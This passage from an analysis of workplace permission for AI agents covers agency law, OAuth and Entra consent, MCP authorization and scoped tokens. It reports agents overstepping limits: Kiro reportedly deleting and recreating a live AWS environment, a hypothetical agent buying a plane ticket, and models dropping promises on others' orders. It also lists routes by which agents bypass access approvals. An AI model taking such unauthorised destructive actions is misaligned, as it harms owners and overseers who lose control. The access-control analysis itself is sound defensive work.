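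Agents also differ from most other tools in that they choose how to do a task. When Marta writes a script to merge duplicate records, she decides in advance how it will recognise a duplicate and which copy it will keep. When she tells an agent to "clean up the duplicates", the model makes some of those decisions while it works. Desai and Riedl note that older software agents had a finite set of responses that people could analyse to find an error, whereas agents built on language models have no obvious limit on what they may do. They mention a hypothetical agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. Kolt (2026) likewise counts discretionary authority among the main problems with AI agents.

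The owner may also have given access because it trusted the holder's judgement. A company might let one experienced administrator delete customer records because she knows the data and would stop if a query matched 40,000 rows where she expected 40. If an agent decides whether to go ahead instead, the company's reason for trusting her no longer applies. This is the kind of substitution the Illinois court had in mind. The agent might well be more careful than she is, and the company would then probably agree if she asked, but it hasn't yet had the chance to decide.

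Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They regard AI agents as software and don't think courts should simply apply agency law to them. It seems right to use the rule on subagents the same way, since it can show what an owner stands to lose when someone or something else takes over the decisions.

The tool argument is convincing when the user has made the decisions. Marta does this when she runs a script that she has read and understood, even if an AI wrote it. She also does it when an agent proposes one command at a time and waits for her approval, as long as she understands each command and would refuse a bad one. The argument is much weaker when she gives the agent only a goal, such as "fix the failing import", and leaves it to work alone.

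If whoever granted the access was relying on the holder personally, that can matter even when the agent has little to decide. If the company let Marta see medical notes because she had signed a confidentiality agreement, she may have no right to send the notes to an outside model provider, even if the agent only counts them.

Many jobs fall in between. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team that runs the servers behind Amazon's coding agent Kiro. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent wrote a diagnosis and recommended a next step within 14 minutes. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's calls to other software. The agent has a lot of discretion over what to look at, but a person makes the important decision about what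 to change.

### The Kiro outage of December 2025

AWS engineers had given Kiro much more freedom a few months earlier. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter.

According to the newspaper's account, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up on which the service ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required for such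 changes.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. An AWS role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or an engineer typing commands by hand, could have caused the same problem. It called the interruption brief and said no customer had contacted it about the outage.

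The two sides also disagreed over a second incident. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times of at least two outages, "small but entirely foreseeable", in which engineers let an agent resolve a problem on its own. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial concerned only which part of the company was involved.

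A similar argument followed in March about outages of Amazon's website and app. Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user error whose effects Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too widely.

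Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts of the December outage can both be correct if the agent inherited a role with overly broad permissions. Amazon doesn't deny that an engineer was using Kiro, and the Financial Times doesn't deny that the permissions were too broad. The role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain the choice to delete a live environment. An engineer working by hand with the same role might have chosen a smaller repair.

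Amazon says that by default Kiro asks before acting, but the public accounts don't make clear whether the engineer had turned this off or had approved the deletion when Kiro asked. If he approved it, the tool argument applies fairly well and "user error" is a reasonable description. If Kiro went ahead on its own, he had handed over the decision as well as the access.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder says this "sits uneasily" with blaming the user, but peer review is a normal remedy for human mistakes too, so the new rule doesn't favour either account. The Stack more usefully points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule is about access for agents.

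### Whether a wide role confers authority

A role that allows more than its owner intended will rarely give someone authority by itself. Under section 2.01, the engineer would have had authority only if he reasonably believed, based on what AWS had said or done, that AWS wanted him to do what the role allowed.

He might have had one if colleagues with the same job had the same role and regularly used it to rebuild environments. He could then fairly have concluded that rebuilding them was part of the job. AWS's intention to give him a narrower role would not have counted against him, because nobody had told him about it.

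But Amazon's own phrase, "broader permissions than expected", makes this less likely. If the engineer expected narrower permissions, he didn't know that he could delete the environment, so he can't have believed that AWS wanted him to. A permission that its holder didn't expect gives them access but no actual authority. He may also have known that such changes normally needed a second approval. If so, its absence should have made him suspicious.

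The railcar case supports the same conclusion, although it was about what an outsider could believe. An email address showed that Arillotta had some connection with Recovery Express but not what he was allowed to buy. A role is more informative because it lists specific operations. But administrators often assign a ready-made role that covers more than the job requires, because creating an exact one takes longer.

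Even if the engineer had been authorised to delete the environment, he might still not have been entitled to leave that decision to Kiro. He had good reason to think AWS wanted him to use the tool, because Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In the terms of the California statute, the target is strong evidence of custom, and perhaps of special authorisation, for ordinary coding work. It is weak evidence that AWS wanted Kiro to decide alone whether to delete a live service, especially since Amazon stresses that Kiro asks for permission first.

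If Marta's company supplies its developers with coding agents and hasn't excluded any code, custom probably entitles her to use one on the 14 company repositories. She could open the production database with the connection string in a colleague's backup script, but nobody gave her that string to use, so she has no right of access to give an agent. She is allowed to use the six company storage areas for her own work, but it's less clear whether she may let an agent use them. If neither custom nor anything the company has told her covers agents, she needs to ask, and in many companies only an administrator can say yes.

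## Deciding whose permission governs when people disagree

Suppose Marta asks whether her agent may work in the company's storage areas. Ivo says yes, a colleague who keeps his drafts there says no, and the customers named in the files never hear about it. People who write about agents disagree over whose permission should govern. Some think Marta's is enough. Others would require the owner's permission, give affected parties a say as well, or let the answer depend on what the agent is about to do.

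### The user's permission is enough

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They reason that a delegate needs no separate right, because a delegate only exercises a right that someone else already has. For example, a relative may make medical decisions for a patient who can't speak, and a hospital that shut out the relative would be shutting out the patient. Pattison and colleagues think a website that blocks a user's agent interferes with the user in the same way. They also compare the agent to a browser, which visitors choose for themselves.

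One objection is that a website may forbid a subscriber from lending her account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an agent gets no private benefit and would never have become a customer.

The user's permission has limits. The agent has to identify itself, keep to the user's purposes and obey any limits that bind the user. The platform may also restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, including harm to other people's privacy, if no milder measure would work.

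The argument is about consumers and large platforms, and it is weaker in the workplace. Unlike a subscriber, Marta has access for her company's purposes rather than her own, so the entitlement her agent would exercise isn't fully hers. She would also be deciding partly for her colleagues, while the relative in the hospital decides for one patient. The reply about the friend doesn't help her either, because employers seldom limit access to customer records out of worry about losing a sale.

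### The owner has to agree

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) holds that a user can give an agent only the permissions that the organisation, as owner, allows in its policy, and that each step in the agent's work needs a separate decision. Reading a record requires access to the source, sending it to a model hosted by another company requires permission to disclose it, and asking someone else to review a draft requires authority to share it. A user may be allowed to do only the first.

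The owner can also settle disagreements between users. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, describes two ways to combine several people's authority. Under an "all-of" rule, everyone relevant must agree, as when a purchase needs approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department. Under an "any-of" rule, one qualified person is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an exception in an emergency. The framework applies the all-of rule unless someone has explicitly declared an any-of rule. If any one user's permission were enough on a shared system, the system would be following an any-of rule that nobody had declared, and the most permissive user would decide for everyone.

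The owner may still be a poor judge of other people's interests. For example, a shop that saves money by sending its customers' complaints to an AI company is not well placed to decide how much those customers mind.

### Affected parties have a say

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) discusses companies that exchange trade documents. An exporter might share a certificate of origin with a customs broker, whose agent then calls in other agents to help. The exporter owns the data but has no part in the broker's decision to use agents, so its position is much like that of an affected party. Lee and Lee point out that in another proposed system, *Overlaying Governance*, anyone who holds a permission can start a chain of delegation, and the data owner has no say separate from the delegator's.

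Lee and Lee propose a ceiling on access, which the data owner sets when it agrees to share. The broker's agent might be allowed to read the public facts and the quantities on the certificate, while any helper could read only the public facts. A helper that checks tariff codes could then do its job, but one that looks up the buyer would be refused. The exporter doesn't need to know which agents the broker uses. Lee and Lee have not tested the ceiling, and they concede that the broker's agent could pass what it had read to a helper.

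*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about assistants that serve a whole team. If the assistant promises Alice to book a room, only Alice, someone she names or someone the operator's policy authorises may cancel the promise. Her manager cannot cancel it by rank alone.

Wei and colleagues tested six models in simulated team chats. With no stated policy, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped a promise it had made to one person in 83% of runs when a colleague of the same rank told it to, and in every run when the manager did. After the researchers added a paragraph stating who could cancel a promise, the model checked with the person it had promised in 98% of cases where someone else tried to cancel. Two smaller models often carried out promises even after someone entitled to cancel them had done so, and the added paragraph did little to help.

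A promise gives someone a stronger claim than appearing in a database does, so the analogy doesn't imply that every customer has a veto. But it does show that someone can have a claim on what a shared agent does without owning the system or ranking above its user.

### It depends on the action

South proposes letting routine, low-risk actions go ahead automatically and sending unusual ones to a person for approval. For agents that control physical systems such as a city's water supply, he would also send any high-consequence decision outside agreed limits to a human operator. On a shared system, two useful tests of whether an action needs other people's approval are whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects something they rely on.

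The argument for this approach is that other people deserve a say in an action largely because of what it might do to them. Asking everyone beforehand achieves little if the action affects only the user's own files, or if a colleague who objects can reverse it the next morning.

However, it gives a lot of power to whoever sorts the actions. Lee and Lee made 90 separate changes to a data-sharing agreement and worked out what each would allow. Six changed only a field's sensitivity label. All six altered what agents could do, but a program that compared the old and new policies flagged none of them. Someone who relabels "delete duplicates" as reversible could similarly change what an agent may do without changing the rule on deletion.

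### The four answers applied

At Marta's furniture shop, Lena and Tomas answer customers from one shared mailbox. Lena wants an agent to sort the mail, delete spam and reply to simple questions. Tomas objects because he keeps track of open complaints by leaving them unread. Marta wants her agent to tidy the team drive, which holds her own folder and a common folder of product photos.

South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a group chat channel. The agent uses her permissions, which include access to salaries, and everyone in the channel can read what it posts.

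The television case needs more caution because an AI agent may not have been involved. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread quickly to other outlets, including Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The loss itself is undisputed. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost, and the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

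*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said it was unclear what had happened. TV4 later said its investigation had blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports this as a finding that no AI was involved. "The human factor" could include a person carelessly letting an agent in, but "not AI" seems to rule that out. The investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, although the press reports give only its conclusion. TV4 also says the backup failed and the raw footage survived.

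The table therefore treats the television case as hypothetical and supposes that an editor at Mastiff did let an agent work on the server.

| Case | User decides | Owner decides | Affected parties have a say | Depends on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Lena may connect the agent | The shop decides for Lena and Tomas | Tomas can object, and so can customers | Sorting goes ahead; deleting and replying need approval |
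| Team drive | The agent may tidy whatever Marta can edit | The shop or its team lead decides | Colleagues can protect their own files | Marta's folder is free; the common folder needs approval |
| Group channel | The agent may use whatever the CFO can open | The company's rules on each document apply | Employees can object to sharing their salaries | Answers from company notices go ahead; salaries need approval |
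| Television server | The editor may let the agent in | Mastiff decides | TV4 can set limits for its programme | Making a preview goes ahead; deleting the edit needs approval |

The answers agree most about Marta's own folder, at least if it holds nobody else's data, and differ most about the mailbox. Lena and Tomas have the same access to the mailbox but want opposite things. If the user decides, Lena can connect the agent and Tomas can't keep it out. Only the owner can give them both the same answer, so the owner's permission seems the right starting point for systems at work.

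On the television server, letting the action determine whose permission governs would have worked only if someone had classified the deletion correctly. An editor who trusted the backup could have called the deletion reversible in good faith.

### What the agent may say in a group channel

The CFO may open the salary file, but presumably she may not post it to the channel herself. Pattison and colleagues would hold her agent to the same limit. This limit is hard to enforce in practice because the file server checks only whether she may open the file.

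One solution is to let the agent use only documents that everyone in the channel may open. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) argues for identifying these documents before the agent retrieves anything, so that restricted information, such as a salary, never reaches the model. Kolhe leads strategy for agent products at Okta, which sells access-control software, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

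Suppose the CFO can open 1,000 documents, and people in the channel ask the agent 40 questions a week, each requiring one kind of document. These numbers are invented.

| Documents | Number | Who may open them | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices | 200 | Everyone | 10 |
| Department budgets | 250 | CFO, controller, analyst, HR manager | 12 |
| Finance reports | 300 | CFO, controller, analyst | 14 |
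| Board papers | 100 | CFO, controller | 1 |
| Salary records | 150 | CFO, HR manager | 3 |

The overlap shrinks as people join:

| Readers | Documents the agent may use | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| CFO alone | 1,000 | 40 |
| With the controller | 850 | 37 |
| With the analyst too | 750 | 36 |
| With the HR manager too | 450 | 22 |
| With a trainee too | 200 | 10 |

With all five people in the channel, the agent can answer only a quarter of the questions. When the HR manager joins, it can answer 14 fewer, even though she can open salary records that the controller and the analyst can't, because adding a reader can only shrink the set of documents that everyone in the channel can open.

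Without the overlap rule, the agent would answer all 40 questions, but 30 of the answers would use documents that at least one reader isn't allowed to open. Only four of those 30 involve salaries or board papers. The other 26 come from budgets and finance reports, which the company might not mind the trainee seeing. She may lack access only because she has never needed it, but the rule excludes those documents just as it would if the company had restricted them deliberately.

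The agent can recover some of the loss by replying privately, since it can use 750 documents when the analyst asks alone. The company could also give the trainee access to the budgets, which would restore 12 answers. A total that reveals no individual's pay may be harmless to share, but someone with authority over the salary records has to decide that.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies a similar rule to an agent's memory. The agent labels each fact it learns with the people present at the time, and may use the fact later only if every current reader was among them. When the agent can't tell who is reading, it uses only public facts. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design, since the rule is a simple membership test.

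Liu also accepts that the rule blocks too much. If the agent learned a meeting date separately from Ana and from Ben, it can't mention the date when both are present, though both know it. The system also can't check each fact in a summary that combines several conversations, so it withholds such summaries from everyone except the agent's owner.

Neither rule fully accounts for people who gain access later. In many chat services, someone who joins a channel next month can read this month's answers. Kolhe notes that the overlap also depends on accurate permissions. He cites four serious security flaws from 2025 as cases where services checked access but not recipients. Those flaws could expose data to an attacker, though, so they are weak evidence of how often agents reveal too much to colleagues.

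### Search law on shared homes

American courts have long dealt with a similar disagreement, in which the police want to search a home that several people share and one of them agrees.

In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested William Matlock in the front yard of the house where he lived and put him in a squad car without asking him about a search. Gayle Graff, who shared a bedroom with him, let them in, and they found nearly $5,000 in a diaper bag in the closet. The Supreme Court held that the consent of someone with "common authority" over a place is valid against an absent person who shares that authority. Common authority comes from joint use of the place rather than ownership. The Court reasoned that people who live together take the risk that one of them will let someone in.

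In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), Janet Randolph agreed to a police search of her home while her husband Scott, also at the door, refused. Police went in and found a drinking straw with traces of cocaine. The Court ruled the search unreasonable as to Scott, because a physically present occupant's express refusal outweighs another occupant's consent. It argued that a visitor would not normally walk in if one resident invited him and another told him to stay out. The Court admitted that it was drawing a fine line, since Janet's consent would have been enough if Scott had been asleep in the next room and the police hadn't asked him.

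If these cases governed the mailbox, *Matlock* would let Lena connect the agent while Tomas is on holiday, but *Randolph* would keep it out if he were there and objected. Their rules have some appeal for colleagues who share a system as equals, but the comparison fails in several ways.

In *Randolph*, the Court assumed that no housemate outranks another, except in recognised hierarchies such as parent and child. Most workplaces have a recognised hierarchy. An employer can also normally decide who uses its mailbox, whereas a landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's flat, because he owns it but doesn't share its use.

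Who is present matters little on a shared system. A police officer at the door needs a simple rule about the people in front of him, but an agent may work at night when nobody is watching. A company can also message everyone concerned before connecting the agent, so it has less reason to ignore those who are away. Unlike housemates, the customers whose messages are in the mailbox never chose to share a space with Lena, so it's hard to say they accepted the risk of whatever she lets in.

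The most important difference between a search and an agent's work is that the agent can change things. Search law gives one person's consent the most weight in common areas, but it should carry the least weight there when an agent edits or deletes files, because everyone has to live with the result. The cases are more helpful about private areas. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a woman who shared a computer could not consent to a search of another user's password-protected files. Similarly, Marta's permission should not be enough for her agent to open a colleague's locked folder on the team drive, even if a fault in the settings makes it possible.

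### What each answer costs

If the user's permission is enough, nobody has to wait. But the owner and the affected parties may learn about the agent only after something goes wrong.

Requiring the owner's permission makes people wait for approval. In a simulation by Lee and Lee, a central office that approved drafts of data-sharing rules needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending largely on how many drafts the organisations sent. Requests to use an agent may be quicker to judge, but approvers who fall behind will be tempted to stop reading them. The requirement also doesn't protect people whose interests differ from the owner's, such as a customer who doesn't want an AI company to see her complaint.

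Giving every affected party a veto soon stops work. If each person has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all n people agree is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% for 10 people and 8% for 50. Even when everyone agrees, the decision has to wait for the slowest reply. A shop with thousands of customers can't ask them all. It can tell them about the agent and let them object, or follow limits they set in advance, but this mainly protects customers who read the notice.

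If the action determines whose permission governs, most work can continue while a few actions wait for a person. Lee and Lee found that automatic checks added only about 20 milliseconds per action, or one second over a 50-step task. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed almost all of that delay, but the system then approved 99 more requests after the permission had been withdrawn. Sorting by action doesn't protect people from an action that someone wrongly classed as harmless. For example, Lena might let the agent read everything in the mailbox without asking anyone, and Tomas would find all his open complaints marked as read the next morning.

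## Getting the owner's approval and limiting the grant

When Lena connects an agent to the shop's shared mailbox, the software may ask only for her approval. The request usually comes through OAuth, the standard behind most consent screens. An employer can require its own approval first, but whether this is the default depends on which company's software it uses.

### What happens when a user clicks "Allow"

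Suppose an outside company makes the agent and the shop's mailbox is with an online mail service. Connecting them takes six steps:

1. The company registers the agent with the mail service and receives a client ID, which identifies the agent in later requests.
2. Lena clicks "Connect mailbox" in the agent's settings. The agent sends her browser to the mail service's login page, along with its client ID and the scopes it wants.
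3. Lena logs in to the mail service. The agent doesn't see her password.
4. The service shows her the agent's name and the scopes, and she clicks "Allow".
5. The service sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. It often gets a refresh token as well, which it can use to obtain new access tokens without asking Lena again.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The service checks the token, then checks whether Lena's account may do what the agent is asking for.

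Some services let any program register itself automatically in the first step. South calls this a critical security flaw because it creates many anonymous clients. Lena then learns very little from the name on the consent screen.

Token formats vary, and some services issue a random string and keep the details on their own servers. In either case, the service can find out roughly the following:

| Field | Lena's token |
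|---|---|
| Issuer | The mail service |
| Subject | Lena's account |
| Client | The agent |
| Scope | Read and change mail |
| Expiry | 3 p.m. today |

None of these fields shows whether the shop allowed Lena to connect an agent. OAuth calls the person at the consent screen the "resource owner", which is accurate when people connect their own mailboxes, but Lena only uses a mailbox that belongs to the shop.

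The token doesn't define Lena's own access either. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that a scope limits what an app may do for a user, while the service still decides whether the user may do it at all. If the service accepts the agent's request to delete a message, Lena's account could delete it, but she may not have been entitled to let an agent do so. SQL would have checked something close to this, since Marta can't share a table unless Ivo has given her the grant option. A basic OAuth consent has no equivalent check, so anyone who can log in can click "Allow".

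A pasted key is weaker evidence still, because it doesn't even show who is using it, as an article from O'Reilly points out.

### Administrator approval in Microsoft Entra

Administrator approval means that someone the organisation has appointed gives permission on its behalf, in place of an individual user's consent. Many companies handle this in Microsoft Entra, which manages their employees' accounts and logins. GitHub has its own approval settings for code.

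New organisations in Entra start with a policy that Microsoft maintains. According to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, this policy lets users approve an app themselves unless the app asks for a permission that normally needs an administrator's approval or is on a list of exceptions. The list includes permissions to read or change files, sites, mail, calendars and chats. It also includes "Mail.ReadWrite.Shared", which covers mailboxes that other people have shared with the user. If the shop uses this policy, Lena can't connect her agent without an administrator's approval.

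The policy has become stricter over the past year. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that, from late October 2025, third-party apps would need administrator approval to access mail and Teams content. Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) extended the requirement to contacts, tasks and information about people, with the change due to reach all customers by early July 2026.

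Neither notice affected apps that already had approval. Changing the settings by hand doesn't affect them either, because Microsoft applies the new settings only to future consents. If Lena connected her agent in the spring of 2025, it may still be reading the mailbox under a consent she couldn't give today. An administrator who wants to stop this has to find the old consent and revoke it.

Microsoft also makes an exception for six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, which users can still connect without an administrator. A comparison of two versions in *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026) shows that the exception was still in the documentation in August 2026.

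An organisation may also have more people who can approve apps than it realises. Entra evaluates each consent policy separately and allows a request if any one policy permits it, even if another excludes it. Microsoft warns that listing the people whose roles have consent policies attached will not identify everyone who can approve access. For example, someone listed as the owner of an app's entry in Entra can approve other programs' access to that app without having any such role. "Owner" is a technical setting here, so the person listed may be a developer who registered the app years ago rather than someone the company chose to make these decisions.

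### Google Workspace's app controls

Google Workspace is more permissive by default. Unless an administrator changes the settings, employees can sign in to any third-party app with their work account, and the app can request access to any data the organisation hasn't restricted. If the shop uses Workspace and has never changed these settings, Lena can connect her agent without asking anyone.

Google lets administrators give each app one of four access levels. A "Trusted" app can use every Workspace service, a "Limited" app can use only services that the organisation hasn't restricted, and a "Blocked" app can't use any. The remaining level, "Specific Google data", suits agents best because the administrator picks the exact scopes the app may request.

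Administrators can also restrict a whole service, such as Gmail. Google then revokes the tokens of apps that the administrator hasn't trusted, so old connections stop working. Cleaning up after years of permissive settings is therefore easier than in Entra, but the restriction may cut off an app that a department relies on.

If the shop blocks apps it hasn't reviewed, it can let employees request them. The administrator's answer applies to everyone in the requester's organisational unit, which might be a department or the whole company. If an administrator approves Lena's agent because she has a sensible plan for it, the approval also covers Tomas and everyone else in their unit, whatever they plan to do with it.

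Google has recently added controls specifically for agents. In May, its *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) introduced a page where administrators can see their AI security settings together. In November, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of Google's servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, such as "search mail" or "create draft". Google's servers include user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls.

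Smith (2026) reports in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that Google's terms will require agents to use these servers from 1 February 2027. The terms also forbid developers to disguise an agent as something else. But classification starts with a checkbox where the developer declares that a program is an AI agent. Agents that use Google's older programming interface will still work after the deadline, although slowly and in breach of the terms. Administrators therefore can't assume that every agent in use will appear as one.

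### Approval through the employer's identity provider

An employee who uses an agent with ten services may face ten consent screens, and the employer may have to set its rules in ten places. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a way to avoid this, became a stable extension to MCP in June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026). It relies on the employer's identity provider, the service through which staff log in to their work software. Okta (2025), which runs such a service, describes an earlier version of this method, called Cross App Access.

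If Lena's agent needs the shop's project planner, the connection works like this:

1. An administrator decides which agents may connect to the planner, and for which groups of employees.
2. Lena logs in to the agent through the identity provider, which gives the agent a token identifying her.
3. The agent sends this token back and asks to connect to the planner. The identity provider checks Lena's groups, her role and any other conditions, such as which device she is using.
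4. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider issues a signed statement, which the agent exchanges for an access token from the planner.

Lena never sees a consent screen for the planner. The token is also much better evidence of the owner's permission than her click on one would be, because the shop has decided that people in her group may use this agent with this service.

The Model Context Protocol project's announcement names Okta as the first supported identity provider. The first agents were Anthropic's Claude products and the code editor Visual Studio Code, and seven services had added support, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. Auth0's *Adopting the Cross App Access Protocol* said Cursor, Docker, Zoom and others were expected to be available through Okta from 24 August. This is a small share of the software companies use. Atlassian also notes that the agent and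 the service must trust the same identity provider.

The extension also controls only whether an agent can connect. InfoQ (2026) cites the writer Ehsan Hosseini, who argues that companies still need separate rules for sensitive actions once an agent is connected. For example, the identity provider can decide whether Lena's agent may use the planner, but that decision doesn't settle whether the agent should delete a particular project.

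Removing the consent screen also has a drawback. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that employees' connections are ready the first time they open Claude. This is convenient, but someone who only wants help with a presentation may start with an agent that can also reach the planner and a database. The owner has approved this access, but nobody has asked whether the employee needs it.

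### What escapes these approvals

All these controls depend on the agent asking for access in a way the organisation can see. A database connection string doesn't pass through a consent screen, so employees may still paste production passwords into agents even if an administrator blocks every unapproved app in Entra. An agent that uses a command-line tool already logged in on a developer's laptop also bypasses the consent screen.

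Agents that work in a logged-in browser also bypass these approvals. If Lena couldn't get approval for a mail agent, she could still open the mailbox in her browser and let a browser agent click through it.

Approved software can also let an agent get around the rules. If Lena connects Thunderbird under Microsoft's exception for mail programs, Thunderbird may store the shop's mail on her laptop. An agent running under her account could read those files without contacting the mail service, so Microsoft's records would show only Thunderbird.

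Stricter approval may make this worse. The Model Context Protocol project argues that repeated consent prompts push people towards workarounds. It gives no figures and was promoting an alternative, but the argument is plausible because pasting a key takes a minute, while an administrator may take days to answer. Employers that want people to ask first therefore need to answer quickly. They should also stop issuing long-lived keys where a service offers something better.

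### Narrowing the grant

An owner who approves an agent can still limit its access. Most limits require the agent to have its own identity, because a restriction on Lena's account would also apply to her own work. If the agent has a separate identity, the shop can let it label messages while allowing only Lena and Tomas to delete them.

#### Scopes and tools

Scopes often allow more than a task needs, and one way to make up for this is to limit the tools an agent can call. Smith found that Google's Gmail server lets agents search and read mail, apply labels and create drafts, but not send anything, even if the user approved scopes that would allow sending. This arrangement would suit Lena well, since the agent could draft replies to simple questions and she would send them herself.

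However, Google chose this limit and doesn't apply it to everyone. Anthropic's connector for Claude advertises sending and forwarding mail, which Smith attributes to partner access. The shop can't assume an agent is unable to send mail just because it uses Google's server, so it has to check which tools each agent gets.

Another approach is to keep the credential away from the agent. In SUDP, a system covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the user approves a precise description of an operation. A separate program holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. This approach would have helped at PocketOS because the agent never receives a credential it could reuse.

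#### Expiry

An access token that lasts an hour limits the damage if someone steals it. But an agent that also has a six-month refresh token can keep renewing its access for six months. South notes that agents need some way to renew tokens because long tasks can outlast them. The owner should therefore set an end date for the grant itself, such as the day a project finishes, and make sure renewal stops then.

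#### Tokens that can only be weakened

An agent may pass part of its work to a helper, which rarely needs all of the agent's access. But if the agent hands over its own token, the helper gets all of that access. Macaroons are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders can't remove, so an agent can limit its token before passing it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions macaroons as the basis of one recent system.

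They use a keyed hash H, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a signature that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and issues token 57:

- The service calculates s₀ = H(K, "token 57") and gives s₀ to the agent.
- The agent adds a restriction by calculating s₁ = H(s₀, "complaints folder only").
- It adds another by calculating s₂ = H(s₁, "until 5 p.m.").
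- It gives the helper the token's number, the text of both restrictions, and s₂.

The service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result is s₂. If the helper deletes "until 5 p.m.", it has to present s₁ instead, which it can't calculate from s₂. The helper can still add a further restriction for a helper of its own.

This guarantees that a helper's token allows no more than the agent's. The O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a similar token, calls for helpers to receive strictly fewer permissions than the agent every time. That seems too strict, since a helper that takes over a whole task may need the same access. But someone needs to make sure that the agent adds suitable restrictions, because the mathematics doesn't stop it from passing on a token without adding any. It also doesn't stop the agent from copying customers' messages into the helper's instructions.

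#### Test and production systems

Separating test and production systems, as Replit now does with its databases, is one of the most effective ways to limit what an agent can do. It works only if the credentials are also separate, which they weren't at PocketOS.

If Ivo copies the customer table into a test system, an agent working there can't damage the original, but it can still disclose the customers' addresses. Invented records avoid this risk, although they may lack the odd spellings and incomplete entries that make the real table hard to clean.

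#### Revocation

The owner should be able to withdraw a grant without changing everyone's passwords. But withdrawing one grant may not end an agent's access if it has several. Suppose Lena and Tomas have both connected the same agent to the mailbox. In VERA, another system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the agent keeps its access after Lena withdraws her grant, as long as Tomas's grant independently gives it access. This is fair to Tomas, but the shop has to withdraw both grants if it wants to remove the agent.

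Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The same survey points out that a stored result can remain after the agent loses access to its source, and that a helper may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. Smith reports that Google's new terms require developers to delete Workspace data when a user disconnects, but the shop would still have to trust the developer to do so.

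### The overlap rule

These limits come from different people, and an action should go ahead only if it satisfies all of them. Let U be the permissions the user holds, A those the agent's own account allows, T those the task needs, and O those the owner permits for agents. The agent's effective permission E is their overlap:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ O

In this invented example, Marta wants an agent to rename the shop's product photos to match the catalogue. The storage service renames a file by saving a copy and deleting the original, so the agent needs permission to delete. It also needs some captions from a colleague's drafts and the photographers' licences from the contracts. The table covers six storage areas, and Marta can open all of them except the one for contracts.

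| Storage area | Marta holds (U) | Agent's account allows (A) | Task needs (T) | Owner permits for agents (O) | Overlap (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product photos | read, change, delete | read, change | read, change, delete | read, change, delete | read, change |
| Catalogue | read, change | read, change | read | read, change | read |
| Colleague's drafts | read, change | read, change | read | none | none |
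| Contracts | none | read, change | read | read | none |
| Sales exports | read | read, change | none | read | none |
| Backups | read | read, change | none | none | none |
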